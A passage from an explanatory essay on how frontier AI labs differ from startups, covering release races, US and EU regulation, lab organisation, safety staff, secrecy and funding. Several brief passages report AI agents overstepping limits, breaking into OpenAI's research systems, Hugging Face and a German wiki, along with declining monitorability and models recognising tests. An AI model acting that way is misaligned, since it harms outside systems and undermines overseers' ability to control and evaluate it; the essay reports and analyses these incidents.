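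Anthropic has already taken some of these steps alone, including the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic also postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. These decisions seem inconsistent with Kaplan's remark in February that holding back alone helps nobody. The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI also show that competition constrains labs less than in Qi's model, where no lab would delay by itself. However, both companies were near the front, and a lab that was behind might have found it harder to pause.

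### Objections to the proposals

The measure OpenAI suggests would be hard to enforce. Different labs' models' losses are not directly comparable, because each lab divides text into tokens differently. According to Davidmanheim, several OpenAI employees replied that labs could easily adjust for this. In theory, labs could divide a model's total error on a shared text by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

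Cheating is a harder problem. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a lab could probably make its loss worse without losing much of the ability it cared about. Ivanov's imaginary model that never writes the letter Z is an extreme example. A limit on pretraining loss would also let labs keep improving their models through later training. They could continue their research too, and so jump ahead as soon as the limit was lifted or a rival broke it.

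O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that loss does not show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems. O'Shei would base the limits on tests of which tasks a model can complete, whether it stays within its permissions, and how safely it behaves in an isolated environment. These tests would measure the danger more directly, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

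Stein-Perlman would instead cap the computing power that labs can use, or require a gap between training a model and using it. Because chips are physical objects, inspectors can count them more easily than they can check a loss figure. But labs keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, which is why a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought loss was a better basis for limits than computing power alone. A workable agreement would probably need several measures, so that a lab could not comply by gaming just one.

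Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit its leading companies. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term to describe Amodei's November plan. Large labs can afford auditors and compliance staff that a new competitor cannot, and a limit on the best models might also protect whichever lab was ahead when it took effect.

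In June 2026 OpenAI proposed federal rules that would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company had specified the override in far more detail than how to measure models, where to set the thresholds or who would assess the models. OpenAI left policymakers to build most of what would make the system work. Amodei's plan is less open to this criticism. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he says federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for negligence.

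Keeping competitors out might even delay releases. Qi finds that more labs make the race worse. In the worked example, a third lab brings the first release forward from 0.38 to about 0.17. This result assumes that the first lab keeps 70% of the market however many rivals it has, which is unlikely. It also leaves out the concentration of power that would follow if only two companies had the best models. Altman and Brockman defend competition as a protection against that.

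The last objection is that foreign labs would not stop, which is partly why Amodei rejects a complete pause. He still thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports tighter controls on chip exports to preserve that lead. Stein-Perlman warns that China could steal whatever American labs had learned during a slowdown, and that the theft would probably end the slowdown. Any agreement to slow down would therefore have to cover security, which is also one reason Anthropic gave for postponing its training run.

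Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Qi describes this as the only functioning system of compulsory approval before release. The system does not limit what Chinese labs may train, so it gives little reassurance to anyone worried mainly about internal models.

### Government vetting in June 2026

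The US government played little part in the timing of releases before 2026. President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report on their largest models, and President Trump revoked the order the day he took office in January 2025. Officials became more worried after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

In early June Trump signed an executive order under which the government could examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the order described participation as voluntary and that officials had not yet worked out the details. A month is not long by the labs' own standards; OpenAI later took 27 days between its first warning about Astra and the model's release.

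The government soon went beyond voluntary vetting. Around 12 June it issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had introduced days earlier. Anthropic took both models offline. It probably had little choice, since a company with customers worldwide cannot easily check every user's nationality.

On 24 June Altman discussed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Two days later OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only customers approved by the government could use the model for now. OpenAI did not name these customers, who numbered about 20. The company said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

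Hours later Anthropic announced that the government would let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. Restoring Mythos first makes some sense if officials cared more about who would use a model than about its abilities, because Mythos went to a few vetted organisations and Fable was for everyone.

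Access widened over the summer and autumn. OpenAI had expected to make GPT-5.6 Sol more broadly available within weeks, and by August ordinary users could use the model as well as vetted ones. Anthropic now offers Fable 5.2, a later model, to the general public.

Many experts thought the government had acted without good reason. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were deciding company by company who could have a new model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

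Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after Anthropic raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. This doesn't show that the June directive was a punishment, but that is hard to rule out without published criteria. Startups that depend on one of these models also face a new risk, because a decision about another company's model can stop their own product from working.

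The government was stricter than OpenAI, which had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold. A month later the same model helped to break into Hugging Face. A limit on customers would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests with the safeguards reduced, though officials might still take it as support for their caution.

### Legal duties around release

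Members of Congress have tried to replace these improvised decisions with a law. LawAI criticised the government for relying on legally doubtful powers not designed for frontier AI, and for giving the affected company no due process. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte drafted a broad AI bill, and on 23 July they introduced its section on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this was only seven weeks after the first public draft, which is very fast for Congress. Amodei was still asking for a federal law at the end of November. Vetting under the June order is officially voluntary, but after what happened to Fable 5, a lab may not feel free to refuse.

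State laws mostly require labs to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks, to protect whistleblowers and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law requires a lab to get the state's permission before a release, but both may still affect timing, because a lab that has published its safety rules will find it harder to skip a test unnoticed.

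The European Union has more power over releases. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A lab doesn't need prior approval, but it risks losing access to a very large market if it releases a model carelessly.

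### Standards, waiting periods and medicines

In Qi's model, a minimum standard works best. If neither lab may release an AI model until its quality reaches 0.93, neither lab gains by rushing, and both release at the best date for society. A tax equal to the harm moves the first release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because the labs are still racing for market share. However, the standard is hard to write. Qi notes that the EU has repeatedly missed deadlines for technical standards under the AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may amount to a delay. Labs could also release a model earlier in countries that do not apply the standard.

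The formula does not support Qi's claim that a lab forced to freeze its model during a compulsory waiting period will finish earlier and release a worse one. If the wait is the same length whether a lab goes first or second, it reduces the profit from each by the same proportion, so the date at which going first becomes worthwhile stays at 0.38. Customers would get the same model later. A lab can also use the wait to improve the filters and monitoring around the model without changing its weights, and Qi accepts that a delay improves quality when development can continue.

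Medicines are the usual example of a product that needs permission:

| | Ordinary software startup | Frontier lab in the US | Frontier lab in the EU | Medicine maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before launch | None | None by law; federal vetting is voluntary | None, but the Commission can restrict sales | A regulator must approve the medicine |
| Main evidence | Whatever the founders choose to collect | The lab's own tests, with some by outsiders | Tests the law requires of the most powerful models | Trials in people |
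| Who judges the evidence | The founders | The lab | The lab, with possible checks by the Commission | The regulator |
| After launch | General consumer and privacy law | Reports of serious incidents under some state laws | Reports of serious incidents, and possible fines | Reports of side effects; the regulator can withdraw approval |

The founders in the dentist example have to protect patients' data, but they don't need anyone's permission to send a reminder. A rival might push them to launch a month early, which is mostly good for clinics because they get the product sooner. The founders can keep improving it after launch, a possibility Qi's model leaves out. Frontier labs improve their products after launch too, but that can't undo an attack carried out in the meantime.

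Licensing would take the final decision about a release away from the company that hopes to profit from it. It would also require the company to prove that its product is safe enough, whereas now critics often have to prove that it is dangerous. But a medicine stays the same after its trials, while a lab may update a model every few weeks and customers connect it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review. If every small update needed one, a lab might delay fixing a fault.

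Medicine regulators can also rely on clinical trials, an established way to measure how many patients recover and how many fall ill. Tests of a frontier model cannot show in the same way whether it would help somebody build a weapon, or whether it would behave well if it detected that it was not being tested. Until researchers develop better tests, a licensing office would have to rely on much the same judgements that labs make now, but it would not be competing with rivals.

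## How labs and startups are organised

As long as no regulator judges frontier models, people inside the labs make the decisions about them. A startup can leave most decisions to two or three people, but a lab has to spread them across thousands of people.

The founders in the dentist example do almost everything themselves. One writes the software, the other visits clinics, and both answer the phone. They can change their whole product in a week because they only have to persuade each other. The number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the number of people, from ten pairs among five people to about 4.5 million among 3,000.

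OpenAI started small and grew quickly. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman remembered starting with "15 nerds sitting around trying to figure out how to make progress". Calvin French-Owen, who had co-founded the software startup Segment, joined in May 2024, when OpenAI had just over 1,000 employees. When he left about a year later, it had over 3,000, and he had been there longer than about 70% of them. French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) describes how this growth strained reporting lines, hiring and the way the company shipped products. Brockman later admitted to "a lot of management debt" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, though he thought OpenAI had since dealt with it.

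### The teams behind one model

Labs draw the boundaries differently, and people often work across them, but the main functions are these:

| Function | Main work | What it often waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Choosing the data and design, and running the largest training run | Chips, and results from small experiments |
| Reinforcement learning | Writing tasks and rewards, and training the base model on them | A base model, and secure environments for it to act in |
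| Evaluation | Measuring abilities and behaviour | A version close to the final one |
| Safety | Reducing harmful behaviour, and building filters and monitors | Test results, and chips for its own experiments |
| Security | Protecting weights, code and test environments | Other teams moving their work to safer systems |
| Infrastructure | Keeping chips, networks and shared software running | New data centres |
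| Product | Building the app, the API and the coding agent | A model, and enough chips to serve it |
| Sales | Finding and keeping customers | A release date and a price |

Most ideas for a new model begin as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger training run. By then, according to French-Owen, the work is mostly engineering, because very large runs fail in unexpected ways and staff have to find out why. Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips.

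Astra's longest known wait came during reinforcement learning. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service that supplied isolated training environments. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows to fit. After the cyber warning of 7 August, they had to move Astra again, to higher-security environments. Outside evaluators then had only days with a nearly finished version. Brockman thinks alignment and safety are becoming bottlenecks in development, according to 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*.

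Research work can also be slow to reach the product. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, its login system could not handle the number of users, and the software that ran the model for them was inefficient. OpenAI's researchers already had faster code, but nobody had moved it into the product until a group of employees put aside their other work to do so. In a company of five, the person who had the faster code would probably also have run the servers.

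### A product built in seven weeks

Parts of a lab still work like a startup. At the beginning of 2025, OpenAI had three or four internal prototypes of Codex, its coding agent, which people had built without asking permission. The company merged two teams to launch it. About eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people from sales and marketing and one product manager built Codex in seven weeks. When they asked the ChatGPT team for help, they got two experienced engineers the next day. French-Owen, who had a newborn at home and worked until midnight most nights, compared the work to his time at Y Combinator.

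The seven weeks covered only the final stage of the work. The team fine-tuned a model that others had spent years developing, and relied on OpenAI's existing systems for running code and training models. It could also reach ChatGPT's existing users, and Codex drew heavy traffic as soon as it appeared in the ChatGPT sidebar. A startup of 17 good people might have written the same software as fast, but it would have lacked the model and the audience. French-Owen was proud of the launch and had left only three weeks before he wrote about it, so his account is probably generous.

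Some of this freedom comes from how OpenAI does research. When French-Owen asked about plans for the next quarter, colleagues told him there weren't any, although the company later began to make them. Researchers chose their own problems, and managers succeeded mainly by interesting them in the right ones. Teams therefore duplicated each other's work, and French-Owen counted about half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues. This waste matters less than it would in a startup, because an engineer's time costs little compared with a large training run, and nobody knows in advance which idea will work.

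### The distance from research to product

Anthropic works in a similar way. Claude Code started as an internal prototype, and in January 2026 the company expanded its Labs group to build more experimental products around what its newest models can do. French-Owen thought the two companies differed mainly in their customers, with OpenAI built around consumers and Anthropic around businesses.

Google's researchers started much further from decisions about what to release. They had a good chatbot in 2021, but other parts of the company decided what reached the public. Google merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind in 2023 and moved the Gemini app team there in October 2024. French-Owen, judging from outside, thought Google still couldn't change direction quickly, but Google DeepMind's release of four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026 suggests that it has become faster.

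Meta went through a similar change later. Its research group, FAIR, had published freely since 2013. In 2023 the company set up a separate group to put generative AI into products, and in 2025 it combined research, product and infrastructure in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, began almost entirely as a research group. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that he did not assign roles in advance and that staff formed teams around ideas. DeepSeek's chatbot app made the lab famous in January 2025, but the lab had already published the methods and weights of the model behind the app.

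All three large American companies have moved research and product closer together. This makes it easier to turn a discovery into something people can use, but exposes researchers to commercial deadlines. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to shield its research from those deadlines.

### Who gets the chips

Inside a lab, researchers with risky ideas compete for chips with the next large training run, safety work and paying customers. French-Owen wrote that nearly every other cost was tiny compared with the cost of chips. One minor feature of Codex cost as much in chips as the entire infrastructure of Segment, his old company, which handled a fair amount of the internet's traffic.

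OpenAI's leaders settle the biggest disputes. Brockman told an interviewer in October 2025 that Altman and Fidji Simo, then head of applications, divided the chips between research and products, and that the heads of research then divided their share. Simo has since left. Brockman now runs daily operations, according to *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026). In October 2026 the company also put a new executive in charge of computing power and data centres, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive*.

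OpenAI cancelled Sora, its video generator, because entertainment was a lower priority than other uses of the same chips, even though Brockman called the technology amazing. French-Owen had described OpenAI as wanting to compete in dozens of fields at once, but a year later it was cutting back.

DeepSeek had a much looser rule in 2024. Liang said anyone with an idea could use the training chips without approval. That may work for a small group who know each other's projects, but a lab with thousands of researchers might never have enough chips free for its next large training run.

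The restrictions on Astra show how quickly a lab can move chips to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models started with nearly three times as many chips as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

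A restriction on one model may therefore slow the lab as a whole very little. Some of the substitute work is probably less valuable, since researchers didn't choose it first, but anyone who wants to slow a lab down still has to consider what else it would use its chips for.

### Research with agents

French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI's models could work for minutes at a time but not yet for hours. By mid-August 2026, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Emberson worked out the recent trend from such figures in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Running agents now competes with other uses of the chips.

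Agents do not replace researchers hour for hour. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* updated the measurements in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

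Agents have changed how teams depend on each other. OpenAI's researchers used to bring problems with their experiments to colleagues' office hours, but at least one team has stopped holding them because so few people came. OpenAI found that the median person's use of agents also rose in other departments between November 2025 and June 2026, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal team. But high-level planning is still a very small part of what agents do in research. People choose the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

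Coding is only part of a project, which limits the total gain from agents. If coding takes four days of a ten-day project and agents make it ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 days, so it runs only about 1.6 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's judgement in August that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, even though Claude wrote most of its code. A startup may gain more from agents, because its founders spend much of their time on ordinary software and do not have to wait for a training run.

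### Safety staff and the power to delay

French-Owen found that more people worked on safety at OpenAI than its critics assumed. These staff focused more on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons than on models that might seek power. In 2026 OpenAI's agents made the danger of power-seeking much less theoretical. The company responded by requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which brought safety staff in earlier.

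Safety staff can recommend a delay, but at OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision on release, so the staff's influence depends on whether leaders listen. Leaders paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and some of them share the safety staff's worries. Pachocki, who directs OpenAI's research, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. But several employees of frontier labs told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

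Leaders also control the computing power that safety research needs. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike's complaint is one side of a dispute, but it shows why staff need to be able to check whether a company has kept a promise of resources.

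### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company did not give more specific reasons.

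The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with people at other companies to make sure AI models can still be monitored, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

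In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to the press and said they had followed "the working norms of the time". They feared that their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they also worried that the company might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denied.

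Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a written rule that staff had long interpreted loosely, then enforced it without warning. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing the rule and the messages. A company needs to protect secrets, especially about models that are good at hacking, and an outside evaluator's involvement does not give every employee the right to share anything.

But outside checking suffers whoever is right. Evaluators learn a lot from employees who can explain a test result or point out where to look. Employees who fear dismissal may share only what a manager has approved. Korbak had also been looking for the cause of Astra's decline in monitorability, which outside testers had too little time to examine. A published rule on what staff may show evaluators would protect employees and make a real breach easier to prove.

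### From open papers to secrecy

OpenAI began by intending to publish its research. In 2020 it still described GPT-3's size and training data in some detail. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, it left out the model's size, design, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Brockman declined to discuss Astra's size and design when Stratechery asked about them.

OpenAI also keeps secrets internally. French-Owen could not tell people in detail what he was working on, and the company restricted access to some of its Slack workspaces. He sometimes read about OpenAI's plans in the press before the company announced them to staff. Most of its safety work went unpublished, which he thought was a mistake. When Brundage left in October 2024, one reason he gave was that OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important.

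DeepMind's researchers could correct an expensive mistake in OpenAI's scaling formulas because OpenAI had published them. If OpenAI had kept the formulas secret, other labs would have avoided the mistake, but OpenAI might have kept making it for longer. Researchers outside the labs can seldom check today's leading models this way, because they lack both the methods and the chips.

Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how to train a model for hacking would help criminals and careless rivals, and DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, cannot withdraw a dangerous model once it is released. Labs have also begun to publish more, including system cards, losses and figures on how they use agents, but they choose what to reveal. Evidence emerged in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page of a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it (Fortune, 2026).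 Protecting the public is a much weaker reason for keeping incidents secret than for keeping methods secret.

### Bell Labs and other ancestors

In size and purpose, a frontier lab looks more like an old industrial laboratory than a startup. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, employed about 15,000 people in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. Its scientists did research that might take decades to pay off, and worked on the transistor without consulting telephone customers, while its engineers worked on a product that millions of people used every day.

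Bell Labs also delayed its announcements. Its researchers demonstrated the transistor in December 1947, and the company told the public six months later, after preparing its patents. In 1952 it taught the technology to other companies that had paid $25,000 towards a licence. Frontier labs rarely teach competitors how to build their best models, even for a fee.

AT&T could be this generous because its near-monopoly on telephone service funded the research and left it without a close rival to hurry it. Google DeepMind is closest to that position because Google makes large profits from other products, but even Google has to respond to rivals' models within months. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to build their businesses while doing the research.

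French-Owen thought OpenAI had started like Los Alamos, the laboratory where American scientists built the first atomic bombs, and had then accidentally created a hugely popular consumer app. The comparison captures the employees' sense of how much is at stake. But Los Alamos worked for a government at war and had no customers. At OpenAI, the longest-serving staff tend to see the company as a research lab, while some of their colleagues measure success in subscriptions.

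Unlike the transistor and the other products of these older laboratories, OpenAI's agents can do part of the company's research. They can work on the design of the next agents and search its files for useful code. OpenAI therefore has to decide what they may read and change, as it does for its employees. In July it gave them too much freedom, and they broke into Hugging Face.

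## Funding and control of the company

Bell Labs could wait decades for returns on its research because telephone customers funded it. A young company has to raise money from investors, who usually provide it in stages so that they can stop if results are poor.

### Why venture investors pay in stages

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and expect most of them to fail. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) studied American startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times what investors had put in, but those produced about half of all returns. Investors could not pick them out in advance. Partners at one successful firm scored each startup when they first invested, and the correlation between their scores and eventual returns was only 0.1.

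Venture investors fund a startup in stages. The first round might pay to show that the technology works, and the second to show that customers will buy it. After each round, investors can refuse to provide more money, and their contracts often let them replace the chief executive. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with heavy research spending and few physical assets. By that logic, investors should watch a frontier lab very closely.

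An invented example shows what staging is worth. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of returning $600 million. In millions, an investor who pays for all of it at once can expect:

0.1 × 600 − 100 = −40

Now suppose the first $5 million buys a test that reveals whether the project will succeed, and the investor spends the remaining $95 million only if it will:

0.1 × (600 − 95) − 5 = 45.5

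The total cost and the chance of success have not changed, but nine times out of ten the investor now loses $5 million instead of $100 million. This turns an average loss of $40 million into an average gain of $45.5 million.

The lean startup method is largely a way to make that first test cheaper. Kerr and colleagues cite industry observers who thought that internet companies that once cost $5 million to set up could start for under $50,000 a decade later, thanks to free software and rented servers.

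### When only a full-size attempt is informative

The average gain shrinks as investors have to spend more before they learn the outcome. If the test costs $25 million of the $100 million, the average gain falls to $27.5 million. At $50 million it is only $5 million, and above about $56 million the project loses money on average. If investors must fund the whole project to learn the outcome, the average loss is again $40 million.

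In renewable energy, for example, a new way of making biofuel has to work in a large plant before anyone knows whether it can be profitable. Kerr and colleagues write that venture investors largely gave up on such companies after a brief and costly period of investment. They contrast this with TerraPower, a nuclear company that can simulate its reactor on a supercomputer before building one.

A lab can use small training runs roughly as TerraPower uses the simulation, but they predict a large model's loss, not its abilities or the demand for it. The lab learns about those only after it has spent most of the money.

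An investor may still have good reasons to pay for the whole attempt. If the prize were $2 billion instead of $600 million, the project would gain $100 million on average even without a test, and labs do tell investors that the prize is enormous. If the investor could recover $50 million from a failed attempt, the average result would rise from a loss of $40 million to a gain of $5 million (in millions, 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 50 − 100 = 5). A cloud company is in a similar position, because it owns the chips that the lab uses and can rent them to someone else if the lab fails.

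### From donations to cloud companies

OpenAI's donors pledged $1 billion in 2015, but only about $130 million arrived. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, almost a year before OpenAI had anything to sell, and reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion more after ChatGPT's success. Microsoft therefore invested in stages, but each stage was very large and followed a new model.

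Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic in a similar way. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in 2023 and initially paid $1.25 billion. It has since raised its total commitment to as much as $33 billion, some of which depends on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment, a platform for trading private companies' shares.

Much of this money returns to the companies that invested it. Anthropic has committed to spending about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Google therefore earns money as a supplier even if its shares in Anthropic lose value. This also concentrates Google's risk, because if Anthropic's sales collapsed, Google would lose a major customer and part of its investment at once.

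### Money before a product

Other labs raised large sums with nothing to sell:

| Lab | Money raised before a product | First product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022 | Claude, March 2023 |
| Inflection AI | $225 million in 2022 | Pi, a chatbot, May 2023 |
| Mistral AI | €105 million in June 2023 | Mistral 7B, a model with published weights, September 2023 |
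| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025 | None by early 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion in July 2025 | Tinker, a service for tuning models, October 2025 |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million in September 2025 | None by early 2026 |
| Humans& | $480 million in January 2026 | None when it raised the money |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion in March 2026 | None when it raised the money |

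Investors in these companies had no customers to study, so they were mostly betting on the founders. Mira Murati of Thinking Machines had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Yann LeCun of AMI Labs had been Meta's chief AI scientist. But founders can leave, as Daniel Gross did when he left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025. Thinking Machines lost three co-founders within a year of its announcement, one to Meta and two to OpenAI.

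A large first round protects a lab from what Kerr and colleagues call financing risk, the danger that a sound project will need more money when investors have stopped providing it. In exchange, the investors lose the chance to withhold money after a bad result. Kerr and colleagues also found that startups first funded in boom times fail more often, but that the ones that succeed are worth more when they are sold or listed. The funding of the labs in the table looks much like a boom, so many of them will probably fail, and that alone would not prove that the investors were foolish.

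Investors in an AI lab can recover some of their money even if its product fails. Inflection raised more than $1 billion after launching its chatbot, Pi, but Pi never found a large enough audience. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. The payment helped Inflection repay its investors. Few startups with niche products, such as software for dentists, could expect a similar deal.

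The sums are also small compared with what frontier research costs. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would have covered about four months of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025, which was $9 billion. A lab can last a few years at most without a product, unless it finds much cheaper methods or more investors.

### Labs with a parent company

A lab can avoid these negotiations if another business pays its bills. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and covered years of losses, including about £477 million in 2019. In return it kept control: DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal status, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

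DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, told 36Kr in 2024 that he had no plans to raise money soon, and that money had never been the company's problem, but getting advanced chips was. He could let staff follow their curiosity because he had no outside investors to answer to. But a parent company can stop funding a lab, and a lab with no customers of its own would then have few other sources of money.

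### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

Anthropic had to open its accounts in order to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus in October 2026 and added results for the third quarter on 2 November. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from documents for investors that the Wall Street Journal obtained, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarised:

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
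|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion, not counting $2.6 billion of pay in shares |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |

The two losses are measured differently. OpenAI's excludes pay in shares, and would be at least $13.5 billion with it included. OpenAI lost about $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, which is an improvement, but the Journal judges that it is still far from making a profit, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

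Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost money in the third. Rijo quotes the company's two main explanations for the loss. It spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Anthropic was short of cheap chips that quarter but had plenty of customers, about 250 of which had each spent more than $10 million over the past year.

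The net loss of $80.7 billion that Anthropic reported in its filing for the first half of 2026 means little, because it reflects how accounting rules treat convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic had borrowed money through these notes, and as its shares became more valuable, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months. By his account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

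Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power are much more important. They totalled $900.9 billion in an updated filing on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Four quarters of revenue at the latest quarter's level would total $67.8 billion, which is less than the first year's computing bill, even before paying staff. After that year, the bill will average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Unless its revenue keeps growing fast, Anthropic will have to renegotiate, resell capacity or raise more money.

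OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025, but a few months later OpenAI reportedly gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. In October 2026 it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

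A startup that followed Blank's advice would expand only as customers arrived. Both labs now have far better evidence of demand than OpenAI had in 2019, and Anthropic learned in the third quarter how expensive it is to order chips late. But today's customers can't predict how much computing power a lab will be able to sell in 2040.

### Who can overrule the investors

Venture investors usually get board seats and a say in who runs the company. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to raise money from these investors without giving them that power.

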